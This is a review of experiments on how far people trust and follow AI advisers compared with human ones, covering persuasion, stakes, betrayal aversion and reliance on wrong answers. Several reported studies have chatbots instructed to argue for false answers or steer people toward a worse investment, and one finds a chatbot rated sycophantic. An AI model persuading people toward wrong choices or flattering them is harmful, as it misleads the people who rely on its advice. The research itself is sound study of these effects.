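Participants didn't benefit from finding the model more persuasive. In the final conversation, advisers argued for the right answer only about half the time, whatever their record. Participants accepted 78% of the model's true answers and 63% of its false ones, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. They ended up right about 58% of the time after talking to the model and 66% of the time after talking to a person. However, the difference in how well they told true answers from false ones could be due to chance ($p = 0.27$). Human advisers were least persuasive when they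 argued for false answers they had rejected in the quiz, succeeding only 26% of the time. Their lack of knowledge or conviction may have protected participants.

A language model can also be more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot raised the share who chose the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively. These advisers had no track record, so the model's advantage came from the conversation.

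### Seeing the advice before judging it

People who say they would rather have a human adviser may be picturing worse AI advice than they would get. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested this in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, using dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They showed GPT-4, a 2023 model, one of Appiah's replies so that it would match his style, and had it write its own. In a pilot study with 187 people, including academics and clergy who specialised in ethics, participants who didn't know who had written the replies preferred the AI's in 57% of comparisons.

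The main experiment had 642 participants, each of whom read five dilemmas. One group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. A second group also read a reply from each, correctly labelled, and chose the AI's 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same replies without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

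Meincke and colleagues conclude that aversion to AI advice shrinks once people see how good the advice is. But they asked the first group whom they would want advice from in the letter-writer's position, and asked the others which reply was more useful to the letter-writer. Someone might think an AI's reply more useful and still want to hear from a person. They acknowledge that some of the rise from 27% to 47% may come from the change in question.

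The change may matter a good deal. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates people who evaluate advice as bystanders from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong preference for human advice in the second group. The participants who saw the replies were closer to bystanders, because they were judging advice to a stranger and faced no consequences if they chose badly.

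The comparison between labelled and unlabelled replies is much cleaner, because only the labels differed. Revealing the source shifted preferences 6.9 percentage points away from the AI. With labels, participants rated the human's replies 0.28 points higher on a seven-point scale. Without labels, they rated the AI's 0.11 points higher, which could be chance. This is good evidence that some people mark down advice because a machine wrote it, even when they can read the advice themselves, though the effect is much smaller than 27%. Meincke and colleagues describe aversion as falling to 46.3% when they hid the source, but that figure is the share of people who liked the human's reply better, and it can't measure aversion to AI when people didn't know a machine was involved.

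On four of the 20 dilemmas, participants were less likely to choose the AI after reading the replies. These dilemmas, such as whether it was all right to move unattended beach gear, were less emotional than the others, and Appiah had said clearly what to do while the AI had been more abstract. People who had seen the AI give good advice on one question would therefore have had some reason to keep checking its advice on the next.

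### What people prefer and what influences them

Meincke and colleagues measured preferences, which people don't always act on. Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, compared preferences with behaviour in a series of investment experiments with more than 1,250 participants, which news outlets reported in November 2026. According to the Ukrainian outlet Ракурс, in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"), participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI. They then made an investment decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change their decision, with real money at stake. Most preferred human advice, but participants gave equal weight to advice from both.

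The researchers compare this to learning styles, where someone may prefer videos but learn more from text. On this view, people's feelings about AI influence which adviser they would choose but have little effect on how much they take from the advice they get.

Musso (2023) presented earlier experiments of the same kind, done with Kappes, in the poster *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*. In these, 138 people played 32 rounds of an investment game and another 578 played 26 rounds. Participants moved on average 43% of the way from their first investment to the recommended one, with no difference between AI and human advisers. They mildly preferred human advice, averaging about 57 on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for an AI) to 100 (a strong preference for a human), where 50 meant indifference. If most people are nearly indifferent, their responses to the two kinds of adviser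 would probably not differ much.

People who strongly preferred one kind of adviser gave its advice more weight. However, participants' stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers did. That makes sense, because people state a preference by comparing a human with an AI, while the weight they give advice shows how they treat the one adviser they have. The apparent gap between what people say and do may therefore come partly from asking which adviser they prefer instead of whether they would take the advice.

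Random assignment matters for the same reason. The experimenters chose each participant's adviser, so a dislike of AI could affect how people used the advice but not whether they received it. Outside the experiments, a saver who dislikes AI may never open the app. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion when people had to choose between forecasters, but the City St George's experiments, in which people were given an adviser, found none. The results are consistent if aversion mostly affects whom people consult.

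Other experiments have found similar gaps between trust and influence. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* reports two studies in which people preferred human experts to AI, more strongly for health care than for finance. Yet they updated their judgements about equally in response to AI in both settings. In the second study, participants also said they trusted medical professionals more than financial ones, so a strong preference for a doctor over an AI may reflect high regard for doctors rather than low regard for AI. The cross-cultural study of moral advisers that Everett and colleagues cite also found that trust and influence differed.

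People can also rate an AI as more trustworthy than a person without relying on it more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after discussing the decision with a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. Donations were about the same in all three groups. Because neither kind of advice changed what people gave, the experiment can't show whether they would give equal weight to AI and human advice that did influence them.

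Human and AI advisers don't always have equal influence, even in finance. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi in which 3,600 Americans responded to predictions for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The predictions came from human analysts, AI or both together, and participants preferred those from human analysts. Women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI were more responsive to the AI's forecasts, so an average across the whole sample can hide differences in how groups treat AI advice.

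### The same accuracy under two labels

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that come close to equalising the accuracy of AI and human advice. In each, 46 participants saw X-rays with a line of advice above them, such as "AI: Fractured", and pressed one key to agree or another to disagree. They believed the advice came from an AI in one block of 196 images and from people in another block of the same images. These people were supposedly other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second.

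In the first experiment, advice from other participants was right 67% of the time and advice from the AI 64%, a small difference caused by a coding error. Participants agreed with both about equally often, but took 90 milliseconds longer to answer when the advice came from the AI. In the second experiment, the radiologists and the AI were each right 60% of the time, and participants took 47 milliseconds longer to answer when the advice came from the AI. When the advice correctly stated that there was no fracture, they agreed with the AI slightly less often than with the radiologists (88% compared with 92%).

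To find out why people hesitated, van Maanen and colleagues used a model in which evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing build up separately. Whichever reaches its threshold first determines the answer. If evidence builds up at rate $v$ and has a distance $d$ to cover, the time to answer is roughly

$$t = t_0 + \frac{d}{v}$$

where $t_0$ is the time needed for everything else, such as pressing the key. Someone who found AI advice less convincing would gather evidence for agreeing more slowly, so $v$ would be lower. Someone who was more cautious would want more evidence before giving any answer, so $d$ would be higher.

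In the first experiment, the estimated rate for agreeing with correct advice was 4.01 for both human and AI advice, but the distance was 3.51 for human advice and 3.90 for AI advice. Dividing distance by rate gives about 0.88 seconds for human advice and 0.97 seconds for AI advice, a difference close to the delay the researchers observed. They conclude that people were more cautious with AI advice but did not see it as less reliable.

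The second experiment supports this less clearly. The probability that the distance was greater for AI advice ranged from 31% to 83%, depending on whether the advice was right and whether the participant agreed with it. Van Maanen and colleagues describe the effect as small, and it was far smaller than participants' general tendency to agree with advice from any source. The participants were members of the public looking at fairly easy images, so they could often see for themselves whether the advice was right, and a label might matter more to people who can't.

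The labels in the second experiment also suggested how skilled the advisers were. "Radiologists" implies years of training, while "AI" could mean anything from a toy to a tested medical device. A user who knew nothing else would have good reason to expect more of the radiologists, and agreeing with them four percentage points more often is not an extreme response. In Colombatto and Fleming's experiment on advice, where the human adviser was just another person, the algorithm had more influence.

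When an AI and a human are equally accurate, the evidence doesn't show that people generally rely more or less on the AI because it is a machine. The remaining differences are mostly small, and their direction depends on who the human adviser is and what the question is about. They are larger when people say whom they would like to consult than when they decide what to do with advice they already have. A good record can matter much more than whether the advice is labelled as coming from an AI. A good record raised the model's success by 35 percentage points in the conversations, while revealing that GPT-4 had written a reply reduced the share of people who chose it by only 7 percentage points.

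It is less clear whether people punish a machine more than a person for the same error, which was the original claim about algorithm aversion. Jones and colleagues gave models and people the same pattern of successes and errors, but the arguments differed too much to settle the question. The one-line hints from their third experiment could provide a better test. Half the participants would see the hints attributed to an AI and half to a person, with the same answers and the same errors in the same order. Any difference in how often they followed the next hint would then have to come from the label.

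## Does having more to lose change trust in an AI adviser?

With £50,000 at stake instead of £50, the saver might change her belief about how reliable her adviser is, or only her willingness to act on its advice. She might also let software handle £50 but want a person to handle her life savings.

Having more to lose can justify checking an AI adviser's advice more, but it seldom justifies changing one's opinion of the adviser. It may also be a good reason to want a human adviser instead, if the user could hold that person responsible for bad advice.

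Very few experiments have varied the stakes while keeping an AI adviser's record the same. Most of the relevant studies measure whether people choose a human or a machine, or how far they act on advice from each, and few measure what people believe.

### Higher stakes with the same adviser

The closest match to the saver's case is a small experiment in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), in which 52 people judged from mock X-rays whether creatures made of blocks had an invented bone disease. They judged 40 X-rays alone, then again with recommendations from an AI that was right on 28 of them (70%). They had also practised on X-rays shown with the AI's suggestion and the correct diagnosis, so they had some experience of its record. For 24 participants, the disease was mild and the bonus for accuracy was £1.50. For the other 28, it was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50.

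With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate. It also gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong, although Johnson had predicted fewer. The table gives the median for each group.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 61% | 67% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 42% | 33% |
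| Trust in the AI (questionnaire score) | 3.38 | 3.38 |

In both groups the two percentages add up to about 100%, so participants showed little sign of telling right advice from wrong. The high-stakes group may simply have followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. But neither difference in the table was statistically significant on its own ($p = 0.51$ and $p = 0.054$).

Taken at face value, the higher stakes changed behaviour but not trust. However, the median participant in both groups gave the diagnoses the top rating for importance, so the high-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake. The groups also had different targets, since low-stakes participants kept the full bonus if they were at least 75% accurate, while high-stakes participants needed 90%. If the bonus shrank evenly to nothing at the lower limits of 60% for the low-stakes group and 75% for the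 high-stakes group, someone who always followed the AI would have kept two thirds of the small bonus and none of the large one. The high-stakes group therefore had more reason to overrule the AI, so it is harder to explain why they deferred to it more.

Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI because they can't verify their own judgement or want to share responsibility. His estimates don't quite support his claim that high-stakes participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice, while in the high-stakes group the time they took made almost no difference.

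Other research on stakes is mixed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people asked for an AI's advice less often when money depended on their answers. Harvey and Fischer (1997) studied advice from humans and found that people gave it more weight when they had more to lose from an error.

Higher stakes might also change which qualities in an adviser matter. In Su's *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, 227 Americans read about a woman who asks a chatbot about a security alert or about wearing a mask. Participants' confidence in the chatbot's competence predicted adherence to its advice whether the risk was high or low, but their sense that it cared predicted adherence only when the risk was low. But the woman was a student in the low-risk stories and over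 60 in the high-risk ones, so her age could explain the difference.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice from AI, tested whether stakes changed how strongly people's judgements of the advice, such as its overall quality and how well it acknowledged risk, predicted their trust. The effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.10$), but would have been just significant without it, at about 0.04. Stakes did not detectably change what predicted people's intention to rely on the advice ($p = 0.74$). Neither test shows whether people trusted the adviser more or less when the stakes were higher.

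### Who should do a dangerous job?

People may prefer a human when a mistake could do serious harm, even if a machine has the better record. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), students at a German university imagined running a business and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry out a service. Each student saw one of six services. Mistakes could do grave harm in three of them (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) but not in the other three (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather).

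The algorithm always had a 70% chance of success, and the human experts had a 60% chance. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the algorithm was worth €2.80 on average and choosing the experts €2.40. Yet students chose the experts more often when the possible consequences were more serious. Filiz and colleagues call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people lower their chance of success by ten percentage points when failure does the most damage.

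This evidence is about the choice between a human and a machine, not about personal vulnerability. The students' pay was the same in all six cases, and only imaginary customers could be harmed. The students also handed over the whole job, whereas someone who takes advice can still check or reject it.

Some students may also have ignored the stated success rates, because a human driver who fails on 40% of trips is hard to imagine, and relied on their own impression that human drivers are safe. Others may have objected to the machine on principle. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) warns against treating all resistance to AI as irrational, since it can express a concern for dignity or human agency. For example, someone might accept a higher error rate to have a person rather than a program assess a defendant's case.

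### Betrayal aversion

People might also prefer machines when they have something to lose, because a bad outcome may hurt more if a person chose to cause it than if it was bad luck. Economists call the reluctance to risk this extra hurt *betrayal aversion*.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, measured aversion to betrayal by letting participants choose between $10 for certain and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In one version, chance decided the outcome. In another, an anonymous partner decided, and the partner would earn $15 by giving the participant $15, or $22 by leaving the participant with $8. In a third version, chance decided but a second person still received the partner's earnings, to check whether participants simply cared how much somebody else got.

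Participants did not say whether they would gamble. They stated the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would do so. This separates willingness to act from belief, because someone with a low opinion of strangers and someone with a high one can still demand the same odds. A person who cared only about average winnings would demand the probability $q$ at which the gamble is worth as much as the certain $10:

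$$15q + 8(1-q) = 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

| What decided the outcome | Average probability demanded |
| --- | --- |
| Chance, with nobody else involved | 37% |
| Chance, with a second person also paid | 32% |
| The second person | 54% |

Participants demanded much better odds when a partner decided the outcome than when chance did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser explain this by proposing that the $8 outcome feels worse when a partner chose it. Replacing the $8 in the equation with an unknown amount and setting $q$ to 0.54 gives about $4, so on average participants acted as if $8 was worth about $4 when a partner had let them down. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) found the same general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

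If people think of an AI adviser as a device with no intentions, its errors should hurt them no more than bad luck, so they should follow it more readily than a human with the same record. This prediction is weaker for users who think the company behind the AI might steer them towards its own products, because they could feel betrayed by the company.

It is also unclear whether betrayal aversion would favour machines more as the stakes rise. If all the sums in the experiment were ten times larger but being let down still cost people the equivalent of $4, they would demand only a 32% chance that a partner would honour their trust, barely more than the 29% that average winnings would justify. If that cost also grew tenfold, they would still demand about 54%. Bohnet and Zeckhauser used only one set of payoffs, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

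### The same advice with a banker present

Breuer, Breuer and Renerken tested this with investment advice in *In Design and Humans we Trust*. In their experiments, 219 people, mostly young and recruited through a German university, divided an imaginary €50,000 between a safe investment and various stocks or funds. Their pay depended on the results. They then received a recommendation and could change their choices. Of the participants, 135 received advice from software alone. The other 84 had a video call with a bank employee, who used the same software and read out its recommendation as the employee's own.

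Participants trusted the adviser more when the banker was present, by about 0.43 points on a five-point scale. But in the fullest analysis, they moved about 16 percentage points less of the way towards the advice. Breuer and colleagues attribute this to betrayal aversion. On their account, people thought more highly of the banker but also had more to fear if the banker let them down.

The evidence for this gap between trust and reliance is fragile. The banker's presence had no detectable effect on how far people followed the advice until the researchers adjusted for personality and cultural attitudes. They also inferred fear of betrayal rather than measuring it, partly because the effect was larger among people who dislike uncertainty. But people can dislike uncertainty without fearing betrayal, and this pattern was no longer significant in one of the researchers' checks ($p = 0.11$).

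Participants with a banker put 53% of their money into risky investments, compared with 59% for those with software alone. Breuer and colleagues think this supports their explanation, because an adviser can only betray someone who takes a risk. But people may also take less risk when a banker is watching. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the banker watch silently while the software gives the advice.

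### The trust game with an AI

Economists often study vulnerability with the *trust game*. One player, the investor, receives some money and decides how much to send to another player, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor has 100 points and sends 50, the trustee receives 150. If the trustee returns 75, the investor ends up with 125, but if it returns nothing, the investor has only 50. The investor gains from sending points only if the trustee returns more than a third of what it receives.

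In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries play this game with an AI as the trustee. Each participant first chatted with a version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about everyday topics such as food. The most humanlike version had a name, a human emoji and a warm, informal manner. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

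Participants found the humanlike chatbot more human and sent it more messages, but they entrusted it with about as many points as the less humanlike version. The full sample was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. The effect may have varied between countries. For example, participants in Brazil reported higher trust in the humanlike version, but the national samples were too small to confirm such differences.

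The experiment shows that making a chatbot seem more human doesn't generally make people risk more on its goodwill. It can't show whether people trust an AI more or less than a person, because nobody played with a human trustee. It also doesn't test betrayal aversion. A direct test would compare the odds people demand from an AI, a person and a lottery with the same payoffs.

The game also differs from advice because a trustee needs no skill to return the points, which makes it closer to a test of moral trust than of performance trust. The chatbot had no track record either, and participants learned that it was trying to maximise its own points. Anyone who took that literally should have sent nothing. Those who sent points may have expected the AI to be fair, enjoyed a gamble or been curious to see what it would do.

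In the standard trust game, the number of points a player sends is both the measure of trust and the amount at risk. Because players choose their own vulnerability, the game can't show how vulnerability affects trust. An experimenter would have to set the amount at risk, for instance by varying how many points players start with and letting them send either all or none.

### Customers at a savings bank

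Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested AI advice on bank customers. In late 2021 they approached visitors to two branches of a large German savings bank and offered them ten personal loans, with €100 to invest or keep for each. Customers decided alone, received advice and decided again. At least one in ten customers would win the actual result of one of their decisions.

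Customers received advice from an AI alone or from a banker who had worked with the AI and had the final say. In a third condition, the banker-and-AI advice was presented as coming from a banker, with no mention of the AI. The AI's recommendations and the banker-and-AI recommendations were each right on seven of the ten loans. On the four loans where both gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. Leaving out the AI's role made no significant difference, so customers seem to have responded to the banker rather than to the combination of banker and AI.

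The banker's involvement raised agreement with the advice by 21.3 points on riskier loans and by 9.4 points on safer ones, but only the first increase was statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that a human matters more when customers feel uncertain. However, the difference between the two increases is about 12 points, and a rough calculation puts its margin of error at about 17 points either way, so the effect may have been equally large for both kinds of loan.

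The riskier loans didn't give customers more to lose, either. Customers could lose at most €100 on any loan, and the riskier loans only made that loss more likely. A loan counted as riskier if the adviser rated the danger of default as more than moderate, which for the AI meant a chance of at least 60%. In such cases the adviser probably recommended keeping the money. If so, customers who followed the advice were avoiding a risk, so their decision is poor evidence that they were more willing to be vulnerable to the adviser.

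In an online experiment with 100 people, Yang and colleagues tested whether customers thought the banker's advice was more accurate. Everyone received the same advice and read that the adviser, either an AI or a banker working with one, was right about 70% of the time. They found no evidence that people followed the banker more because they expected better advice. Their results pointed to emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, especially when they were uncertain about an investment. Su found almost the opposite. When the risk was high, a chatbot's apparent warmth no longer predicted whether people followed its advice.

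This evidence that the banker changed feelings more than beliefs is only suggestive. Answers to the three questions about the adviser's competence were not very consistent with each other (a reliability of 0.41, where 1 is perfect), and the researchers dropped one of the questions. Such a noisy measure could easily miss a real effect on beliefs.

The customers also behaved differently from the students in the robo-advice experiments, who seemed to follow advice less when a banker was present. The savings-bank customers read that a banker had worked on the advice, while a banker read the software's recommendation to the students in person. People may find a banker's judgement reassuring but feel self-conscious in front of one. The savings-bank result is still the opposite of what betrayal aversion predicts.

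### People who feel more vulnerable

People also differ in how vulnerable they feel when they depend on others. Those high in *attachment anxiety* tend to worry that people close to them will reject or abandon them. Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI*, studied whether this affects how people take advice. In their first experiment, 196 people estimated the weight of a person in a photograph, received an estimate from an AI or a human, and revised their own. People with higher attachment anxiety relied more on the AI's advice, but attachment anxiety was not significantly related to their use of human advice. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, which used prompts to put 248 people in an anxious, avoidant or secure frame of mind.

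However, Gillath and colleagues reported in 2021 that people higher in attachment anxiety said in surveys that they trusted AI less. Both findings could be true, because anxious people may distrust AI in general and still find its advice easier to accept than a person's. Shu and colleagues suggest that AI advice appeals to them because it seems objective and carries no threat of rejection.

Another possibility is that anxious people doubt their own estimates. That doubt alone should also lead them to take more advice from humans, unless their wariness of people offsets it. Asking participants how confident they were in their first estimates would help distinguish these explanations. People also have almost nothing to lose when guessing a stranger's weight, so the experiments don't show whether someone high in attachment anxiety would rely on an AI when choosing a pension or deciding whether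 to have an operation.

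## Does needing the adviser make people trust it more?

The saver may need her adviser because she can't check its advice, is short of time, doubts her own judgement or has nobody else to ask. These are good reasons to follow the advice more, but not to think better of the adviser.

She might have a higher opinion of the adviser anyway. Depending on an adviser you think is poor is uncomfortable, and someone who can't recognise errors will notice fewer of them. Few experiments both vary how much people need an adviser and measure trust separately from reliance.

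### Doubting one's own ability

The classic research on self-confidence is about factory automation. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to three automatic controllers. As they worked, they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and Neville Moray, who published the work in 1994, found that use of the automation followed the difference between the two ratings. Operators tended to hand over control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to keep it when their self-confidence was higher.

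Suppose three operators give these ratings out of 10:

| Operator | Trust in the automation | Confidence in own control | Difference | Likely choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 8 | −2 | Manual |
| B | 6 | 3 | +3 | Automatic |
| C | 4 | 2 | +2 | Automatic |

A and B trust the automation equally, but only B uses it. C also uses it, despite trusting it less than A does. If a fault lowers B's trust from 6 to 4, the difference is still positive, at +1, so B will probably keep using the automation. On this account, self-doubt increases reliance without changing trust.

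Lee built a statistical model from trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias for or against automation. It accounted for 61% to 87% of the variance in how much operators used the three controllers. Part of this close fit came from the biases, which matched operators' general attitudes to automation. Lee also measured self-confidence without manipulating it. Operators who chose manual control got more practice at it, so their choices may have affected their confidence as well as the other way round.

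### Being unable to check

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 participants each played a student planning next semester's courses with a human adviser. They could not check the adviser's guidance.

About half of the participants saw the student pick an invalid course and the adviser at first fail to notice. Some of these participants then saw the adviser find the mistake by checking a rule book. Others saw the adviser ask an AI assistant to verify the choice, or saw an AI that monitored the conversation flag the problem without being asked. In every case, the student ended up with a valid schedule.

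The mistake still greatly reduced trust in the adviser. Without an AI, average trust in the adviser was 85 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 64 when there was one. When the adviser consulted the AI, the averages were 83 and 67. Participants also rated an adviser who had made a mistake as less honest and less well-meaning, although overlooking a course requirement is poor evidence of dishonesty or ill will.

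Participants showed no detectable increase in trust when the AI had corrected the adviser's mistake, compared with when there had been nothing to correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the AI as carrying out a procedure, with no judgement of its own to trust. People who already expected software to apply a rule book correctly would also have learned little from seeing it do so once. The AI was never wrong in this experiment, so participants could not compare its success with a failure.

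Participants may have held a mistake against the adviser less when an AI was involved. A mistake reduced their willingness to use the adviser again by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale when there was no AI, 1.2 points when the adviser consulted one, and 0.6 points when the AI monitored automatically. However, these drops did not differ statistically significantly overall, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

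Because nobody could check the advice, the experiment can't show whether being unable to check raises trust. Giving half the participants the rule book would have tested that. The experiment does show that people who can't check don't trust blindly, since one visible mistake lowered their opinion of the adviser even after someone had corrected it.

### Ability, trust and wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured people's ability as well as their trust. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5 cents.

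Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with access consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without access solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when the chatbot was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

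Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand a tool a limited task, such as a sum, and keep control of the reasoning. But the experiment didn't measure scrutiny, so someone who checked an explanation and missed the flaw would look the same as someone who never checked. The 80% figure also overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to think of themselves, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many who "followed" a wrong answer would have given it anyway.

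Participants also took a two-minute reasoning test and rated their trust in AI. Those who scored higher on the test were less likely to follow wrong advice, with the odds falling by about three quarters for each standard deviation in score. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, with odds about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation in trust. Yet reasoning ability and trust were nearly unrelated. No correlation among the personal traits Shaw and Nave measured was stronger than 0.19, so reasoning ability explained at most about 4% of the variation in trust.

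People who were worse at checking the answers therefore relied more on wrong ones without trusting AI much more. This is some of the best evidence that inability to check affects reliance but not trust, but it is correlational. A general reasoning test is also a rough measure of whether someone could check a particular answer. Participants rated their trust after using the chatbot, so that experience may have influenced their ratings.

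### Being short of time

Someone in a hurry has good reason to accept advice without checking it. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the one puzzle everyone had to solve without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%, so people under time pressure needed help more.

People with a time limit didn't use the chatbot more, though. They consulted it on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for people without a limit. When they consulted it, they followed 72% of its wrong answers (compared with 75%) and 67% of its right answers (compared with 80%). One explanation is that typing a question and reading the reply also take time, so a deadline makes it harder to consult the chatbot as well as to think. Advice that appears on the screen unasked would be a better test of whether hurried people rely on an adviser.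 The experiment's hypotheses were about use and accuracy, not whether a deadline changes people's opinion of the AI.

The third experiment tried to make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92% compared with 88%). So at least some of the people who accept wrong answers could have rejected them. But the same participants received both the money and the feedback, and the feedback also gave them evidence of how often the chatbot was wrong, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from trying harder and how much from knowing the chatbot's record.

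### When people can decline to answer

The puzzles gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues tested what happens when people can say "I don't know". In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some had access to answers from a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

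In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across all groups with no money at stake, AI access reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. AI access raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

The drop in correct answers is the most informative result because it shows that people relied on the AI more than they needed to. If they had used it only for questions they would otherwise have skipped, they would have got as many right as before. Instead, they asked it about more than five of the six questions and gave up right answers for wrong ones.

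Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had no track record to go on and never learned which answers were right. In the experiments with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" earned nothing. Someone who thinks an answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect to gain

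$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10 \text{ cents}$$

by giving it, so it is worth answering whenever $p$ is above 50%. A participant who expected the AI to be right 80% of the time would expect to earn 6 cents per question. That expectation was badly mistaken for these questions, but holding it wasn't necessarily careless. With no money at stake, a wrong answer cost no more than no answer.

The money did make people more cautious. The table gives the results of an experiment with 843 people. Those who could win or lose money got a reminder of the payments before every question.

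| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said "I don't know", no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Said "I don't know", money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27% | 16% |

Money increased "I don't know" answers by similar amounts with and without AI, so the gap between the two groups stayed at about 30 points. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller increase when AI was available. Money also reduced the harm to accuracy from 17 points to 11. The results were much the same in another experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

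The researchers didn't measure trust, but they list it as one possible explanation. They also suggest that having an answer available may make committing to one seem easier, and that a fluent reply may suppress the doubt that would otherwise make people pause. A person could fill in the AI's answer without trusting it at all if leaving a blank seemed worse.

### Having nobody else to ask

People may also turn to an AI because they don't trust the people around them. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 Colombian undergraduates whom they would consult in 30 imaginary situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. The options were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. Students chose an adult 35% of the time and the chatbot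 28%. In the three situations the researchers analysed in detail, students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose the chatbot.

This result is only suggestive. Students had to pick one of five options, and anyone who ruled out the three human ones had only the chatbot and the voice assistant left. These students may have relied on the chatbot as the least bad option without trusting it any more. The study's models also predicted choices weakly. Given one student who chose the chatbot and one who didn't, they would correctly identify the one who chose it between 54% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

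A better experiment would give everyone the same AI with the same record and give only some of them a human adviser as well. If the people without a human adviser followed the AI more but rated it no higher, they would be relying on it because they had no alternative.

### Does use create the need?

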